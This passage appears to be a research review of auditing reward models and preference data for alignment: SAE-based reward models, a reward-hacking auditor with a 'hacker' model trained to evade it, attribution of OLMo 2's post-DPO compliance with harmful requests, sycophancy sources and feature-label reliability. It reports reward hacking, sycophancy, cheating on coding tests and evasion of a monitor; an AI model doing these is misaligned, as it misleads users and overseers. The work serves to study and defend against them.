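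Each part of the reward then comes from a particular feature, and changing a feature's weight affects only the responses in which that feature is active. When the researchers changed the weight of one safety feature, the rewards for safe answers to safety questions rose and the other rewards hardly changed.

In the version built from an 8-billion-parameter model, 192 of about 65,000 features can be active at once, so a full explanation of one score may have 192 terms. Each term also needs an accurate label. GPT-4o described one positively weighted feature as being about ethical considerations, but one of the example texts is a standard invitation to ask further questions, so the weight may partly reward a polite closing line.

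SARM scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2, slightly above the 71.8% of an older Skywork model of ordinary design. But Zhang and colleagues took the ordinary models' scores from the benchmark's leaderboard instead of training one under the same conditions as SARM, so the effect of SARM's design on accuracy is uncertain. The pretrained features seem to help, since replacing the SAE with a randomly initialized layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4%. The newer Skywork model in the table above, which has no built-in SAE, scores 87%.

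In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner comparison. They leave the language model unchanged and use an existing SAE to find 128 features that are active more often in preferred responses and 128 active more often in rejected ones. They measure how far a response's activation vector points in each of the 256 feature directions, then train a small network to turn these measurements into a score. With Gemma 2 9B as the base model, the network came within 0.3 percentage points of a version trained on the full activation vector on all three datasets.

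When the researchers used both versions to select data for DPO, the model trained on SparseRM's choices scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher on the three benchmarks. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the selected directions changing less between the training data and the model's own responses, though differences this small could also be due to chance.

Using the 256 directions makes the model harder to interpret than using the SAE feature values themselves. A feature value is usually zero, but a response has some value in every direction, and the small network then mixes these values. Using the feature values instead lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Random directions did about as well as the feature values, so good accuracy does not show that the model relies on the concepts in the feature labels.

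### Asking people to correct the model

The label on the bread pair does not show how much of response A's lead comes from accuracy and how much from bullet points. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, try to find this out by asking the person who made the choice.

A language model first writes reasons for choosing either option in many pairs, then groups the reasons into a short list of dimensions, such as humour and suspense for films. It then judges which options have more of each dimension, and the researchers use these judgments to find a direction for each dimension in a text-embedding space. After each choice a person makes, the system shows three guesses in plain words, such as that the person loves suspense. The person can confirm or remove a guess, or choose another level from a five-point scale. The preference model starts from these answers and adjusts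 to fit the person's choices.

Two preregistered experiments tested this with about 450 people each, one on moral dilemmas and one on films. Each participant made 20 choices. Using ten named dimensions instead of ten random ones improved predictions of held-out choices by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Confirming or removing guesses added another 4.5 points for dilemmas but nothing for films. Choosing a level added 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films.

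Readable dimensions were no less accurate than ten principal components, but Wojtowicz and colleagues did not compare them with a full-sized reward model. They also generated 15 dimensions for chatbot responses, such as conciseness and structure, but did not test these with people. The 15 dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between responses, compared with 15% for the ten film dimensions, so ten or fifteen named qualities may be too few for a chatbot.

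The film experiment also shows a risk of plain-language explanations. People preferred the profile that included their confirmations and removals, even though it predicted their choices no better. If an auditor finds a reward model's description of itself convincing, that is little evidence that the description is accurate.

### Flagging suspicious rewards during training

Developers can also monitor the reward model's activations while the policy trains. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train a classifier, which they call the auditor, to estimate the probability A that a response earned its reward honestly. During RLHF, the policy then receives

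adjusted reward = r(x, y) · A^γ

where γ sets how severe the reduction is. At γ = 1, a response with a reward of 5 and an A of 0.2 receives 1.

The auditor learns from a second language model, the hacker, which generates responses meant to earn high rewards without being flagged. The researchers measure how far each response's reward exceeds that of the preferred response in the dataset, and whether its activations differ from the rejected response's in the same direction as the preferred response's do. They count a response as an exploit if it earns a high reward but its activations differ in an unusual direction. This test could also count a response as an exploit when it is better in a way the dataset does not contain.

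The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Behaviour | SFT model | RLHF without KL penalty | RLHF with KL penalty | RLHF with auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% | 36.4% |
| Average length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 261 | 157 |
| Cheating on coding tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% | 18.4% |

In the sycophancy experiment, the auditor barely reduced helpfulness, which was 78.6 compared with 79.2 in RLHF without a KL penalty. The KL penalty reduced it to 70.1. With the auditor, the share of coding solutions that passed held-out tests rose slightly, from 37.1% to 38.4%. Retraining the reward model on the hacker's responses helped less than the auditor did, leaving sycophancy at 43.1% and cheating at 32.3%.

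Multiplying the reward causes a problem because preference training fixes only the differences between scores, so the position of zero is arbitrary. If a suspicious response has a reward of −5, multiplying by 0.2 raises it to −1, which increases the reward for a response it was meant to penalize. The method therefore depends on where developers set zero. The auditor is also limited by what the reward model represents. If nothing in the activations reflects whether the starch explanation is true, the auditor cannot use its truth to recognize an exploit. The auditor outputs only a single probability, so someone still has to read the flagged responses to learn which behaviour they share.

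### Why DPO is harder to inspect

DPO produces no separate reward model. Anyone with the trained policy π and the starting model π₀ can calculate the implied reward, β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). Before training, this reward is zero for every response, so there is nothing to inspect until the policy has begun to learn behaviours from the preference data. With RLHF, developers can examine and repair the reward model before they train a policy on it.

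The implied reward is also harder to break down into features. An ordinary reward model computes its score from one activation vector, usually at the last token. The implied reward is a sum over tokens, so for a 200-token answer it depends on 200 predictions from each of two models. A feature in the trained policy may be active only because it helps predict text, so a researcher would have to compare its effect on the probabilities in both models. SARM's weights and the auditor's multiplier also can't be applied directly, because standard DPO doesn't use separately computed scores.

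Developers can still use a reward model to choose the preference pairs for DPO. Liu and colleagues had the policy write both responses in each pair, and discarded the pair if SparseRM scored the intended winner below the intended loser. With Gemma 2 2B, this filtering raised post-DPO accuracy on a safety benchmark from 73.4% to 79.5%. Developers could also train a reward model on the same pairs and inspect it as a stand-in for the DPO policy. But many reward functions fit the same pairs, so the stand-in might reward bullet points where the policy had learned to favour accuracy. For a model such as Olmo 3 Instruct, auditors get more direct evidence from the preference pairs and from the checkpoints before and after DPO.

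## Tracing an unwanted behaviour back to training examples

Developers who find an unwanted behaviour in a model need to know which training examples produced it. Data attribution methods score each example by how much it contributed to the behaviour. Developers can then remove or relabel the highest-scoring examples and retrain the model, which also tests whether the scores were accurate.

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri (2026) tried this on a fault in OLMo 2 7B that nobody had planted. After SFT, the model refused certain harmful requests. After DPO, it still refused them on their own but often complied when the user added a harmless instruction about the form of the answer, such as its length. Xiao and Aranguri noticed this in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and took 120 such prompts from it as a test. Each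 checkpoint answered every prompt 100 times, and GPT-5 mini judged the answers. The share of harmful answers rose sharply from SFT to DPO, and the effect was even stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version.

### Matching the change to training pairs

The method turns the change in the model into a direction in activation space, does the same for each preference pair, and looks for pairs whose direction matches. To measure the change, the researchers take prompts that the two checkpoints answer differently. They run both answers through the SFT checkpoint, average the activations over each answer's tokens, and subtract:

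b = average over prompts of [a(p, DPO answer) − a(p, SFT answer)]

For a preference pair, they subtract the rejected response from the preferred one in the same way:

d = a(x, preferred response) − a(x, rejected response)

The pair's score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

score = (b · d) / (‖b‖ · ‖d‖)

The score runs from −1 to 1. If the preferred response complies and the rejected one refuses, the pair points in the direction the model changed and scores high. If the labels are swapped, it scores below zero. The bread pair would probably score near zero, because neither response refuses.

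To find prompts for b, the researchers had Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests. They kept the 150 on which the model gave harmful answers only after DPO and only with an added instruction about form. To check b, they added it to the SFT model's activations as a steering vector. The rate of harmful answers rose sharply when the request included such an instruction and hardly changed otherwise. The direction therefore seems to capture this particular fault, although the SFT model may just be closer to complying with requests that include the instruction.

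Xiao and Aranguri then ranked all 378,000 pairs in the DPO dataset. The highest-ranked pairs mostly contained sexual or insulting requests, such as one for a poem mocking a public figure's looks, and in these the preferred response complied while the rejected one refused. The lowest-ranked pairs contained similar requests with the labels reversed. They also included a request for a sarcastic critique of a children's television show, for which the preferred response was a refusal. The scores therefore seem to separate compliance from refusal more than harmful requests from harmless ones.

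### Retraining on edited data

The ranking shows only that some activations resemble others. To test whether the top pairs caused the fault, the researchers made three edited versions of the dataset and ran DPO on each, starting from the SFT checkpoint every time.

| Edit to the preference data | Reduction in harmful answers | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% | Slightly more needless refusals |
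| Swap the labels on those pairs | 78% | Slightly more needless refusals, slightly worse mathematics |
| Remove every pair with a response from any of four models | 84% | No significant change in mathematics |

Swapping the labels worked better than removing the examples, which suggests that many of the labels were wrong. The labels came from GPT-4o rather than from people. Several models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, GPT-4o graded the answers, and the highest-graded answer became the preferred response.

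For the third edit, the researchers looked for models in the pool whose winning responses appeared unusually often among the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs. The best result came from a variant of the ranking that compares each pair with the 150 prompts one by one and keeps the highest similarity. The ordinary ranking led to a different set of four models, and removing those helped less. The 84% is hard to compare with the 63% because this edit probably removed far more data. If all 20 models appeared equally often, dropping four would remove about 37% of the pairs, compared with 8% for the first edit.

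The researchers compared the probe with two other ways of ranking the pairs. One sorted them by the difference between GPT-5 mini's toxicity ratings for the two responses, and the other used gradients. The probe did best when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, but both alternatives did better when they removed 3,000, the smallest number tested. A team that wants a short list to read by hand might therefore prefer one of the alternatives.

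Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with GPT-5 mini. These figures exclude the cost of finding the 150 prompts that both the probe and the gradient method relied on. That search involved generating 3.2 million answers (8,000 requests, with and without the added instruction, from two checkpoints, 100 times each) and scoring them with GPT-5 mini. Ranking the dataset with GPT-5 mini required only about 756,000 scores. Starting from nothing, the probe may well have been more expensive than GPT-5 mini, though a smaller search for prompts might have been enough.

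### Using gradients

The gradient ranking is an adaptation of a method by Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, who wanted to select useful training data rather than trace faults. Their starting point is a standard approximation. If a model takes one training step on example z, its loss on a test example z′ changes by about

−η · ∇L(z) · ∇L(z′)

where η is the step size and ∇L(z) is the gradient, the direction in weight space that raises the loss on z fastest. When the two gradients point the same way, training on z also improves the model's performance on z′.

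Xia and colleagues add up this quantity over several checkpoints, with a correction for the Adam optimizer, which most developers use for language models. They replace the product with a cosine because the product favours short responses, which have larger gradients. To save memory, they train a small set of added weights instead of the whole model and compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers. In their experiments, training on the highest-scoring 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples often beat training on all of them. Xiao and Aranguri applied the method to OLMo 2, using the DPO loss. Their test examples were 150 pairs in which a harmful answer was marked as preferred.

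Gradients have an advantage in principle because they estimate how training would change the weights, while the probe only measures resemblance. But the gradient of a test answer reflects everything in it, including its topic and wording. In an example from *Concept Influence*, a model fine-tuned on misaligned opinions answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. The ordinary gradient method traced the answer to training texts about subjects such as legal terms and tax relief.

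The paper's remedy is to replace the test answer's loss with the activation along a chosen direction v, such as a persona vector for "evil":

influence of z = −∇(v · a) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here, a is the activation vector on the test text, and H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves as the weights change. The influential texts found with this formula were about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

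Computing this takes as long as the ordinary method, about 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, even without inverting H. The paper therefore simplifies it in two steps. The first step replaces H with the identity matrix and ignores how differently the two texts depend on the weights. The result is roughly the projection difference used with persona vectors, and it takes 142 seconds to compute. The second step also leaves out the model's own response, which reduces the score to a dot product, v · a, and the time to 57 seconds. Scores based on probes are therefore rough approximations to influence.

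The dot-product approximation worked best on ordinary chat data. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on a public set of conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Using only the 5% of conversations that the dot product ranked safest produced the same instruction-following score, but an "evil" score of 0.8. When the researchers instead fine-tuned models on mathematics problems with deliberate mistakes and tested for "evil" answers, the dot product sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples.

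In the OLMo 2 case, the unwanted behaviour resembled the preference pairs that caused it, since both involved complying where a refusal was possible. Methods that need little compute do well under these conditions. The probe's advantage over gradients might not hold when a behaviour looks nothing like its cause.

### Searching for contradictory labels

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, start from the labels instead of a behaviour. They look for preference pairs whose labels conflict with those of similar pairs. For each of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, they find the 15 others with the most similar prompts. Qwen3.5-9B then reads the conversation with both responses and predicts which one the annotator preferred, first on its own and then with one neighbour and its label as an example:

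shift = log P(label | neighbour shown) − log P(label)

A strongly negative shift means the neighbour's label points to the opposite answer. The name comes from the Shapley value, a game theory formula that averages each neighbour's contribution over every possible group of neighbours. Showing one neighbour at a time takes much less computation, and its rankings had an average correlation of 0.66 with estimates of the full value on another dataset. Scoring all of HH-RLHF took 9.7 GPU-hours.

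Song and colleagues flagged the 8,500 pairs whose average shift was most unusual for their neighbourhood, in either direction. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared each with its most contradictory neighbour and found the flagged pair at fault in 32.4% of cases, compared with 14.9% for randomly chosen pairs. The audit found 3,873 flawed records, counting faulty neighbours. In some, the annotator had preferred a harmful instruction to a safe refusal. No person checked these verdicts, and such judgments can vary between models. In a smaller audit of HH-RLHF's test data, three models from different companies all agreed on only 48% of the comparisons.

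The training results were consistent with most of the verdicts being right. Early in a DPO run, when the losses on flawed and clean pairs were still nearly equal, the next stretch of training moved the model away from the labelled preference in 56.7% of the flawed pairs and 37.0% of the clean ones. The model was learning from the rest of the dataset to reject many of the flawed labels.

That may be why repairing them changed so little. Accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 68.5% to 69.0%. On 142 test pairs with corrected labels, the best version of the cleaned data raised accuracy from 69.0% to 72.5%, or five more pairs. Some of this gain is probably real. In a further test with five random seeds, every model trained on repaired data beat every model trained on the original data on those pairs.

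This kind of audit is better at finding isolated mistakes than at explaining a recurring behaviour. If annotators reward flattery throughout a neighbourhood of similar examples, the labels agree and none stands out. In the OLMo 2 data, the audit would probably show that similar requests have opposite labels, but someone would still have to decide which label was right.

### Behaviours without a small set of responsible examples

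Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, applied the probe method to a different fault. They asked OLMo 3 7B factual questions and, when it answered correctly, told it the answer was wrong. The SFT model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time, and the DPO model 32%. Removing the 60,000 preference pairs that the method ranked highest did not reduce the switching.

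This version of the method differs slightly from the original. According to its formula, the activations for the DPO model's answers come from the DPO model itself, so the behaviour vector also includes general differences between the two networks, which could have made the ranking worse. But other evidence also suggests that no small group of pairs was responsible. A search of about 260,000 pairs found only 11 in which a user corrected a fact, and none in which the model gave up a right answer. About 75,000 pairs, chosen at random from one of the dataset's two main types, were enough to produce the whole effect.

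Blank and colleagues found a likelier cause in the choice of models that wrote the responses. About half of the pairs favour a response by Qwen3 32B over one by Qwen3 0.6B, and the larger model gives in to users 22.5 times as often. The researchers trained 15 new models on responses from other combinations of writers. The ratio between the two writers' rates of giving in predicted the trained model's rate fairly well (R² = 0.76). A model trained on the original Qwen pairs alone gave in 35% of the time, and one trained on the same pairs with all the labels swapped gave in 0.6% of the time. The second model may simply rarely change its answers, right or wrong, since the test includes only questions that the model has already answered correctly. The experiment still shows that the difference between the writers matters, which no ranking of individual pairs had revealed.

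Another group of researchers had similar trouble with SFT data. They trained Olmo 3 on a sample of 25,000 examples and chose several of the resulting habits to trace, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with each of four attribution methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. Removing random examples generally worked just as well. Training on coding problems alone still produced many of the habits, perhaps because the model had already learned to act like a chatbot in an earlier stage and needed little further training to do so. The main exception was refusal, which did respond to filtering. If refusals are unusually easy to trace, the success with OLMo 2 is weak evidence that the method will work on other behaviours.

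### What a ranking leaves unexplained

Researchers who tried to forecast Olmo's values raise a general objection to attribution, which is that some training example will always rank highest, whether or not it explains the behaviour. They found that after DPO, Olmo 3 went along with a user who seemed to be having delusions. The highest-scoring training pair favoured compliance, which seems to explain the behaviour, but the lowest-scoring pair favoured refusal, and the scores do not explain why the model failed to learn from that pair. If DPO had made the model more cautious instead, the same method would have ranked a pair favouring refusal highest.

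The pairs favouring compliance may have outnumbered the others, but the same researchers found Olmo's caution easier to strengthen than to undo, so numbers alone cannot fully explain the behaviour. The cause could also lie in pairs that score near zero. For example, many harmless requests in the OLMo 2 data might come with a word limit that the preferred response always respects. The model might learn from these pairs to prioritise such instructions, even when the request is harmful. Since neither response refuses, the pairs would rank far from the top. Removing them and retraining would test this idea.

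Retraining without certain pairs measures only how much of the fault would remain if everything else stayed the same. Xiao and Aranguri's result shows that the 30,000 pairs together contributed a good deal to the fault, but not which of them mattered or where the remaining 37% of the harmful answers came from. It also does not show that the pairs left in the dataset are harmless, because different pairs can teach the same behaviour.

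In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to a broad set of test questions were misaligned. They then ranked the examples by influence. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%, so the ranking was informative. However, training on only the low-ranked examples still produced a misaligned model. The rankings also worked best for the model that had produced them, so a list of harmful examples from one model may not be reliable for another.

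Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for each edit, with different starting weights and data orders, because a single run can mislead. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, showed how misleading a single run can be in an experiment where the cause was known. He used reinforcement learning to reward a small model for using a nonsense word, then tried to identify the responses that had earned the bonus. Ranking training steps by the size of their gradients, without reference to the word, did more than four times as well as chance. In two of three runs, it matched or beat every method designed to find the behaviour. In this kind of training, a group of responses with equal rewards produces no gradient, so large gradients mostly marked the steps where the bonus had made the rewards unequal. When Nautiyal tried to identify individual responses, the results changed from run to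 run.

That confusion does not arise in DPO, where every pair produces a gradient at the start of training. The experiment still shows why a comparison with random removal, which Xiao and Aranguri included, may be too easy a test. A ranking should also beat simple alternatives, such as ranking by gradient size or response length.

### Looking for behaviours nobody has named

Xiao and Aranguri also tried to find faults without knowing what to look for. Unlike forecasting from the data, this requires the trained model. They took random prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and computed a separate behaviour vector for each one, instead of averaging over prompts chosen to show a known fault. They compared each vector with a random sample of training pairs and arranged the similarities in a grid. They then used a clustering algorithm to place similar rows next to each other, and likewise similar columns.

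Of the blocks that stood out, one reflected changes in formatting and another reflected longer greetings. Two contained harmful requests that the SFT model had refused and the DPO model had answered. The matching training pairs rewarded compliance in one of these two blocks, but in the other they rewarded refusal, the opposite of what the model had learned. The grid shows this conflict in the data but does not explain why the model learned to comply.

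The researchers do not claim this technique alone would have led them to the original fault. The blocks mixed requests with an added instruction about form and requests without one, so someone would still have had to work out what made the model comply. They suggest that automated labelling of the clusters might help. They also knew about the fault before they made the grid, and an auditor without that knowledge might have seen only a general weakening of refusals.

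## Whether feature labels mean what they say

An SAE produces numbers, so the feature labels in an audit, such as "refuses the request", are a language model's guesses from a few sample texts. If a label is wrong, developers may relabel the wrong preference pairs or test for a behaviour that the audited model never learned.

### Labels that do not predict the feature

The clearest failure so far comes from *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, October 2026), which examines how much of people's judgement of creative work can be put into words. The researchers assembled 144 criteria for stories on a Reddit writing forum, such as whether the prose reads well aloud. Together, the criteria reached an AUC of 0.667 in predicting which stories readers upvoted. A model trained on the text itself reached 0.79, so it had learned something that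 the criteria missed.

To identify the missing part, the researchers trained an SAE on that model's activations for 7,008 stories and found 194 features that tracked it. They labelled each of the twelve strongest features based on the stories that activated it most. One label was "domestic subversion via intimate voice". A language-model judge then scored every story against each label. The rank correlation between the judge's scores and the feature's activation was between 0.00 and 0.11 for eleven of the labels and 0.24 for the other. Adding all twelve labels to the criteria raised the AUC by only 0.007.

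These labels are worse than too broad. If a feature were active in 5% of stories and its label fit all of those plus another 15% of stories, the label would still have a correlation of about 0.46 with whether the feature is active. Spangher and colleagues conclude only that the labelling failed, because the test can't show whether a better label exists.

The labels that Movva and colleagues gave to features of preference data had an average fidelity of 0.33. Part of the difference from Spangher and colleagues' result comes from the choice of features. Spangher and colleagues looked only at features that tracked what 144 criteria had missed, which are probably the hardest to name. Movva and colleagues tried to name every feature, including obvious ones such as formatting. They also compared answers to the same prompt, which largely share a subject, whereas two of Spangher and colleagues' stories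 could differ in almost any way.

The two studies also tested their labels differently. Movva and colleagues chose the best of five descriptions and tested it only on pairs where the feature was active. Spangher and colleagues used every story, so a label also scored lower if it fit stories where the feature was inactive. Movva and colleagues used statistical significance to decide which labels to keep, but weaker correlations become significant as the sample grows. With 7,008 stories, a correlation of about 0.04 would be enough.

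The less favourable result is therefore a reason to doubt labels for subtle or unfamiliar features, which an audit is supposed to discover, but not labels such as "uses headings and bold type". The favourable result may also be hard to reproduce. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) reports difficulty in replicating Movva and colleagues' features, and some of its own features received nearly identical labels. It also found that, on PRISM, the strongest predictor of how its reward models performed was which model wrote each response. A feature labelled as a neutral tone could therefore partly be tracking the style of one chatbot.

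A label can also get a low fidelity score because of the judge. In another part of their study, Spangher and colleagues turned 89 written descriptions into automatic measurements and checked each against 14 items. Only 47 measured what they named. The judge marked 99% of jokes as using a cheap or overused move, because it read one joke at a time and had no information about which jokes are common. The label may have been sensible, but nobody could use it to predict anything.

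### Concepts that split or disappear

Even an accurately labelled feature may represent only part of a concept. In feature splitting, a concept represented by one feature in a small SAE is divided among several in a larger one. A refusal feature, for example, might split into separate features for apologizing, citing a policy and suggesting a helpline. Each could have only a small effect, and an auditor might overlook all of them.

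*A is for Absorption* (2024) measures splitting with a simple concept, the first letter of a word. The researchers train a classifier on the single most useful SAE feature, then on the best two, and so on. If accuracy jumps when they add the second feature, the concept has split. In one SAE for Google's Gemma 2 models, this happened for words beginning with L but not N. Splitting was more common in sparser SAEs.

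Feature absorption is harder to notice. It occurs when a feature fails to activate on some texts that contain its concept, because a more specific feature already represents the concept there. Suppose that every recipe in the SAE's training text includes a numbered list. The SAE could represent a recipe with two active features, one for recipes and one for numbered lists, or it could add the list direction to the recipe feature and use only that one. Both reconstruct the activations equally well, but training favours the second because it is sparser. The list feature then activates on numbered lists everywhere except in recipes.

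Every text that activates this feature contains a numbered list, so the feature's label will look perfect to an auditor who reads only those texts. The auditor can discover the gap only by looking for lists that don't activate the feature, which a fidelity test restricted to active pairs never does. An audit that misses the gap would underestimate how strongly the preference labels reward lists in cookery. *A is for Absorption* found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs.

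Bhalla and colleagues group features that tend to be active in the same texts, partly to undo splitting. Grouping probably helps less with absorption. If the recipe feature replaces the list feature, the two will rarely be active together and are likely to end up in different groups.

Other concepts may never get a feature. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial activations whose underlying directions they knew. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, made by adding about 20 directions from a set of 3,200. They trained four types of SAE with the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAEs reconstructed about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all common ones, while the fourth,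 TopK, recovered 43%.

Movva and colleagues and Bhalla and colleagues both use BatchTopK, one of the three SAE types that did badly. Fitting 3,200 directions into 100 dimensions is hard, and real activations may be easier in some respects. Still, the result suggests that an SAE can reconstruct its data well yet miss most of the rare concepts, and a dangerous habit may well be rare.

### Good scores for nearly random features

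The usual evidence for a label is that a language model can use it to predict which texts activate the feature. Korznikov and colleagues found that such predictions are almost as accurate for features whose directions were kept close to their random starting points. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B in the ordinary way, and again with each feature's direction constrained to a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the ordinary BatchTopK features and 88% for the constrained ones.

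"Random" is an exaggeration here. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a learned component three-quarters as long as the random one, and the encoder, which decides when a feature is active, was trained without restriction. When the researchers fixed the encoder at random values instead, only about 30% of features scored above 70%. They present the work as a criticism of current tests rather than of SAEs.

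*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs trained on the activations of language models with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. In many settings, the labels for these SAEs' features scored about as well as labels for features from trained models. The random models' features presumably respond to particular words in the input. A label can therefore describe a feature accurately without describing anything the model has learned.

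*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an SAE can pass functional tests without its features being reproducible. If a second SAE trained on the same model gives a different list of features, an auditor has to ask which findings depend on the choice of SAE.

### Features that do not affect behaviour

A feature can closely track a concept without affecting the model's behaviour. For example, a feature might be active whenever a user sounds upset but have no effect on whether the model flatters the user. Fidelity tests and regressions measure only correlation, so detecting this requires a causal test, such as removing the feature and checking whether the behaviour changes.

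The two kinds of evidence, interpretability scores and steering results, agree only loosely. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared 90 SAEs on how interpretable their features were and how well those features could steer a model. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was about 0.30. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs. When the researchers selected the features most useful for steering, the association fell to about zero.

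Paulo and colleagues tested individual features by intervening on them and checking whether a description could explain the effect on the output. The effects of SAE features were easier to explain in later layers than in early ones, while random features had uninterpretable effects even in late layers. This kind of test can therefore distinguish learned features from random ones in cases where reading the activating texts may not.

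Some causal tests fail to distinguish ordinary SAEs from restricted ones. In one used by Korznikov and colleagues, the researcher replaces some of the features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72. But the test learns which of 73,728 features to swap, so it may find a combination that works even if no single feature means much. An audit that reports one feature needs a test of that feature, with random features for comparison.

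A negative result can also mislead. If refusal is split across three features, removing one may change little because the other two remain. Removing all three would be a fairer test, although it risks removing other things too.

### Probes and plain reading

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs had failed at a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They had hoped that a few SAE features would recognize harmful prompts disguised with new jailbreaks better than a linear probe, which can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. Instead, the probe achieved an AUC above 0.999 on the new jailbreaks. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. The team decided to give basic research on SAEs a lower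 priority.

The same project included a success closer to auditing. The researchers noticed that a feature for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts very well. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect punctuation instead of harm. They cleaned the data before running the comparison, which probably helped the probe perform best.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found such flaws using simple baselines instead of an SAE. According to Smith and colleagues, one way was to read the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe. In a forum post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and colleagues recall that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

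Results from 2026 are more mixed but have not overturned the verdict on detecting known concepts. SparseRM's SAE directions performed close to full activations but did not clearly beat them. In the ETH Zürich study of reward models, SAE features identified reworded pairs far better than averaged activations did, but the averaged activations were a weak baseline because they scored no better than guessing.

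The main competitor to SAEs for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for is a language model that reads the data. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used both methods to propose differences between sets of model responses, and counted a proposal as valid if a judge confirmed a difference in frequency of more than one percentage point. SAEs had a higher success rate when the researchers compared many models at once, possibly because the language-model methods lost detail by summarizing or clustering the differences. Language models remained useful for comparing two models, especially when cost didn't matter.

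A preference dataset has only two sets to compare, the preferred and rejected responses, so reading the responses may be enough to find its most general habits. SAEs are probably more useful when an auditor wants to compare hundreds of groups of prompts. Neither method is sure to find subtle habits. Spangher and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 write new criteria from examples where their trained model did well and the existing criteria did badly. On stories, the new criteria did not improve prediction, and neither did criteria written from a random split of the examples.

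### Findings that arise by chance

An accurate label is little help if the effect attached to it is noise. If an audit tests 10,000 pairings of a prompt cluster with a response cluster, and none has a real effect, about 500 will still pass a 5% significance threshold.

An auditor might try to remove these by splitting the dataset in half and requiring the effect to have the same sign in both halves. That leaves about 488. To see why, let z₁ and z₂ be the test statistics in two equal halves. With no real effect, they are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The statistic for the whole dataset, and a measure of how much the halves disagree, are

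z = (z₁ + z₂) / √2

d = (z₁ − z₂) / √2

These are also independent standard normal variables. Multiplying out gives z₁z₂ = (z² − d²) / 2, so the halves have opposite signs only if d is larger than z in absolute value. A pair that passed the threshold has a z beyond ±1.96, so d must be even further from zero for its halves to disagree. Both exceed 1.96 in absolute value with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and d is the larger in half of those cases, which gives 0.00125, or 12.5 pairs in 10,000. The halves nearly always agree because the auditor chose the pair for its large total, and the halves add up to that total.

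A fresh sample of the same size has no such connection with the selection.

| Requirement | Pairs that pass, out of 10,000 with no effect |
|---|---|
| Significant at 5% in the dataset | 500 |
| Also the same sign in both halves of that dataset | 488 |
| Significant at 5%, with the same sign in a fresh sample | 250 |
| Significant at 5%, and again in a fresh sample in the same direction | 12 or 13 |

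In practice, some effects will be real. If 200 of the 10,000 were real and each test detected 80% of those, the first test would yield 160 real effects and 490 false positives. A second test on fresh data would leave about 128 real effects and 12 false positives, raising the share of correct findings from 25% to 91%.

Without fresh data, the auditor can select pairs in one half of the dataset and test them in the other, but this reduces sensitivity. A real effect with an expected z of 3 in the whole dataset has an expected z of 2.1 in each half. The chance of detecting it falls from about 85% in a single test of all the data to about 32% when it must be detected in both halves.

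Bhalla and colleagues rely on effect size and a training run instead of a 5% threshold. Ranking by effect size also has a weakness. An average over 100 pairs is twice as noisy as one over 400, so small groups can produce large effects by chance.

A fresh sample shows whether annotators, or whatever produced the labels, would favour the same feature again. Only a training run can show whether the model learns the pattern from the existing dataset, which could happen even if the pattern is an accident that would not recur in new data. The run is best repeated with several random seeds and compared with a run on shuffled labels.

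## Testing audits on models with planted behaviours

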